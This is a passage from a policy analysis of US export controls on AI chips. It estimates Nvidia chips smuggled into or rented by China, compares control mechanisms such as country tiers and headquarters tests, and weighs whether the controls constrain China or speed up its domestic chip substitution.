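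A license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would have made Megaspeed's suppliers apply before shipping. It might not have stopped the sales, since a fast-growing cloud company has a plausible reason to buy chips. The headquarters test already applied, but sellers could use it only if they knew who owned the company. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If BIS had established who owned Megaspeed in 2023, Singapore's tier would have mattered much less.

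### Chips that never had to enter China

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies own or rent in other countries. These may amount to just as much computing power.

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have bought many advanced chips through an enforcement gap that BIS addressed in its May 2026 guidance. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia*, cites a Reuters report that hundreds of thousands of chips went to such buyers. The figure comes from a single unnamed person in the chip supply chain. If it is right, and even 200,000 of the chips were Blackwells, the subsidiaries acquired about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or three-quarters of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

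There are reasons to doubt it. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed the company of the license requirement by letter, so Nvidia at least should not have been confused. But the letter may not have reached every server maker and distributor that resells Nvidia's chips. American officials also disagreed. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some worried Chinese firms had used the gap, while *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that others disputed that it had ever existed.

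Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* suggests the gap could explain Malaysia's surge in imports. This is unlikely because the surge came in March 2025, two months before BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

Chinese firms may have obtained more computing power by renting it than through smuggled chips, and until November 2026 renting was mostly legal. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from about 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts those that companies bought for their own use, which leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. That is a very high upper bound on what Chinese firms could have used. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows what share they rented, but 5 percent would be 450,000 H100 equivalents, and 10 percent would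 be 900,000, more than the central estimate for smuggling.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for firms that cannot buy the chips. BIS seems to have reached a similar view that summer. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers it reached through Thailand, as Gear Live reports. No court or agency has tested that accusation. Four months later BIS named Thailand as a diversion risk.

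### Which controls stop which routes?

A country tier works best against smuggling, and even there it works only in the countries on the list.

| Route | Country tier | Headquarters test | Site rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips into China | Blocks some sales in listed countries, but smugglers can move | Fails if a front company hides its owner | Can reveal missing chips, usually after they have gone |
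| Buying chips for a subsidiary abroad | Works only in listed countries | Works anywhere, if the seller can trace the parent company | Can confirm who runs the machines |
| Renting chips abroad | Works only by keeping chips out of the country | Works if officials apply it to tenants as well as buyers | Works if auditors can see customer records |

If BIS had put Malaysia on its list in 2023 and done nothing else, a Chinese company could still have bought chips for a subsidiary in Brazil or rented them in Japan. Under the headquarters test alone, it would have had to hide its ownership in every country, which is harder. A determined company can do that, so a country list still has some value as a second check where many front companies operate.

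Closing one route also shifts some demand to the others. According to SemiAnalysis, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, Chinese developers may move training to China after the November 2026 rule while running finished models abroad. This fits the rule, which restricts training more than it restricts running models. Training in China would require more domestic chips, licensed H200s or smuggled Blackwells. A rule against rental could therefore make smuggling more profitable, at least for a while.

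### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from domestic production and legal imports. Smuggling added more, but the amount is estimated only as a range.

| Smuggled (H100 equivalents) | Total in China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
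| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

These totals help to show what a better country list could achieve. Suppose one had prevented half of the smuggling in the central case, or 330,000 H100 equivalents. China's total would have been about 18 percent lower. If its stock of computing power doubles every year (an assumption, chosen for simplicity), a loss of 18 percent sets it back by

log₂(1 ÷ 0.82) = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months.

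If Chinese firms replaced half of the lost chips by renting abroad, the delay would be about a month and a half. A few months can matter when the lead is only months long. But the estimate overstates the effect of country lists, because stopping half of all smuggling would require most smugglers to give up instead of moving.

Even with the smuggled chips, China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford.

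The gap is even wider between the largest sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its computing power from satellite images. They counted rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the machines inside could use, and excluded one zone whose buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. Moving fans and visible vapor showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what chips were inside.

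The site has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has the computing power of around 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

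Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power of smuggled chips is eight times that of the Horinger site. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in China, they alone would exceed the site's present capacity. The smuggled total is close to the computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, about 690,000 H100 equivalents.

The United States has a sevenfold advantage over China in chips, but its models are only months ahead. Wang puts the lead at six to nine months, and Sebastian Raschka's comparison of open and closed models put it at about three. Chinese developers have learned from American models' answers, rented chips that aren't included in counts of hardware in China, and found efficient ways to train. The sevenfold figure also compares whole countries, while progress at the frontier depends on the few developers with the largest clusters. So even a substantial cut in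 China's computing power might have only a modest effect on its best models. It would have a more visible effect on how many people and companies those models can serve.

### The best case that controls bind

China is short of computing power, and the behavior of its companies reflects this. SemiAnalysis found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. The smuggling of Nvidia chips also suggests a shortage, since a country with plenty of good chips would have less reason to smuggle them.

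Export controls can also raise the price of the chips that are smuggled past them. Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer gets only half to two-thirds as much computing power for its money. The buyer also has no warranty and can't count on the next shipment.

The gap in chip production is larger than smugglers could easily fill. Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

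11 × 9 = 99

so Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much as before and would still reach only about 11 percent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, draws the policy conclusion in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*: Huawei can't catch up, and the controls should stay.

Licensed sales to China could undo much of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2026 that case-by-case review could allow up to one million chips into China, nearly all of them H200s, and that these would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. A million H200s would also exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China. Licenses for China therefore matter at least as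 much as Malaysia's tier for limiting China's computing power.

### The best case that controls speed up substitution

Critics reply that controls gave Chinese chipmakers a large home market without Nvidia, which their government could not easily have arranged. Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China was 66 percent in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expected it to fall to about 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market. Chinese chipmakers can use the revenue from this market to develop better chips, and every Chinese developer who rewrites software for Huawei's hardware makes it easier for the next one to switch.

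Some developers have already switched to Chinese chips, or say they have. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware is good enough to train large models, even if it costs more. Restricting exports to other countries could add to this shift over time by giving Huawei customers abroad, once it has chips to spare.

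This argument is stronger over the long term than over the next few years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is still unreliable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. More demand also doesn't give Huawei the memory and chipmaking machines it lacks.

It is not clear that looser controls would slow China's shift to domestic chips, either. Washington made H200 sales to China possible again in January 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that this had changed China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. American rules favor using H200s inside China, so a Chinese company would struggle to use them while following both governments' wishes.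 The original controls probably persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, and selling it more chips now is unlikely to change that view.

Most of the evidence on both sides concerns controls on China itself, especially those on memory and chipmaking machines. Country tiers have a smaller, separate effect by making those controls harder to evade through other countries. Tiers can also backfire if they alienate allies, because losing the cooperation of South Korea, the Netherlands or Japan would probably help Chinese chipmakers more than ranking Thailand or Brazil more accurately would hurt them.
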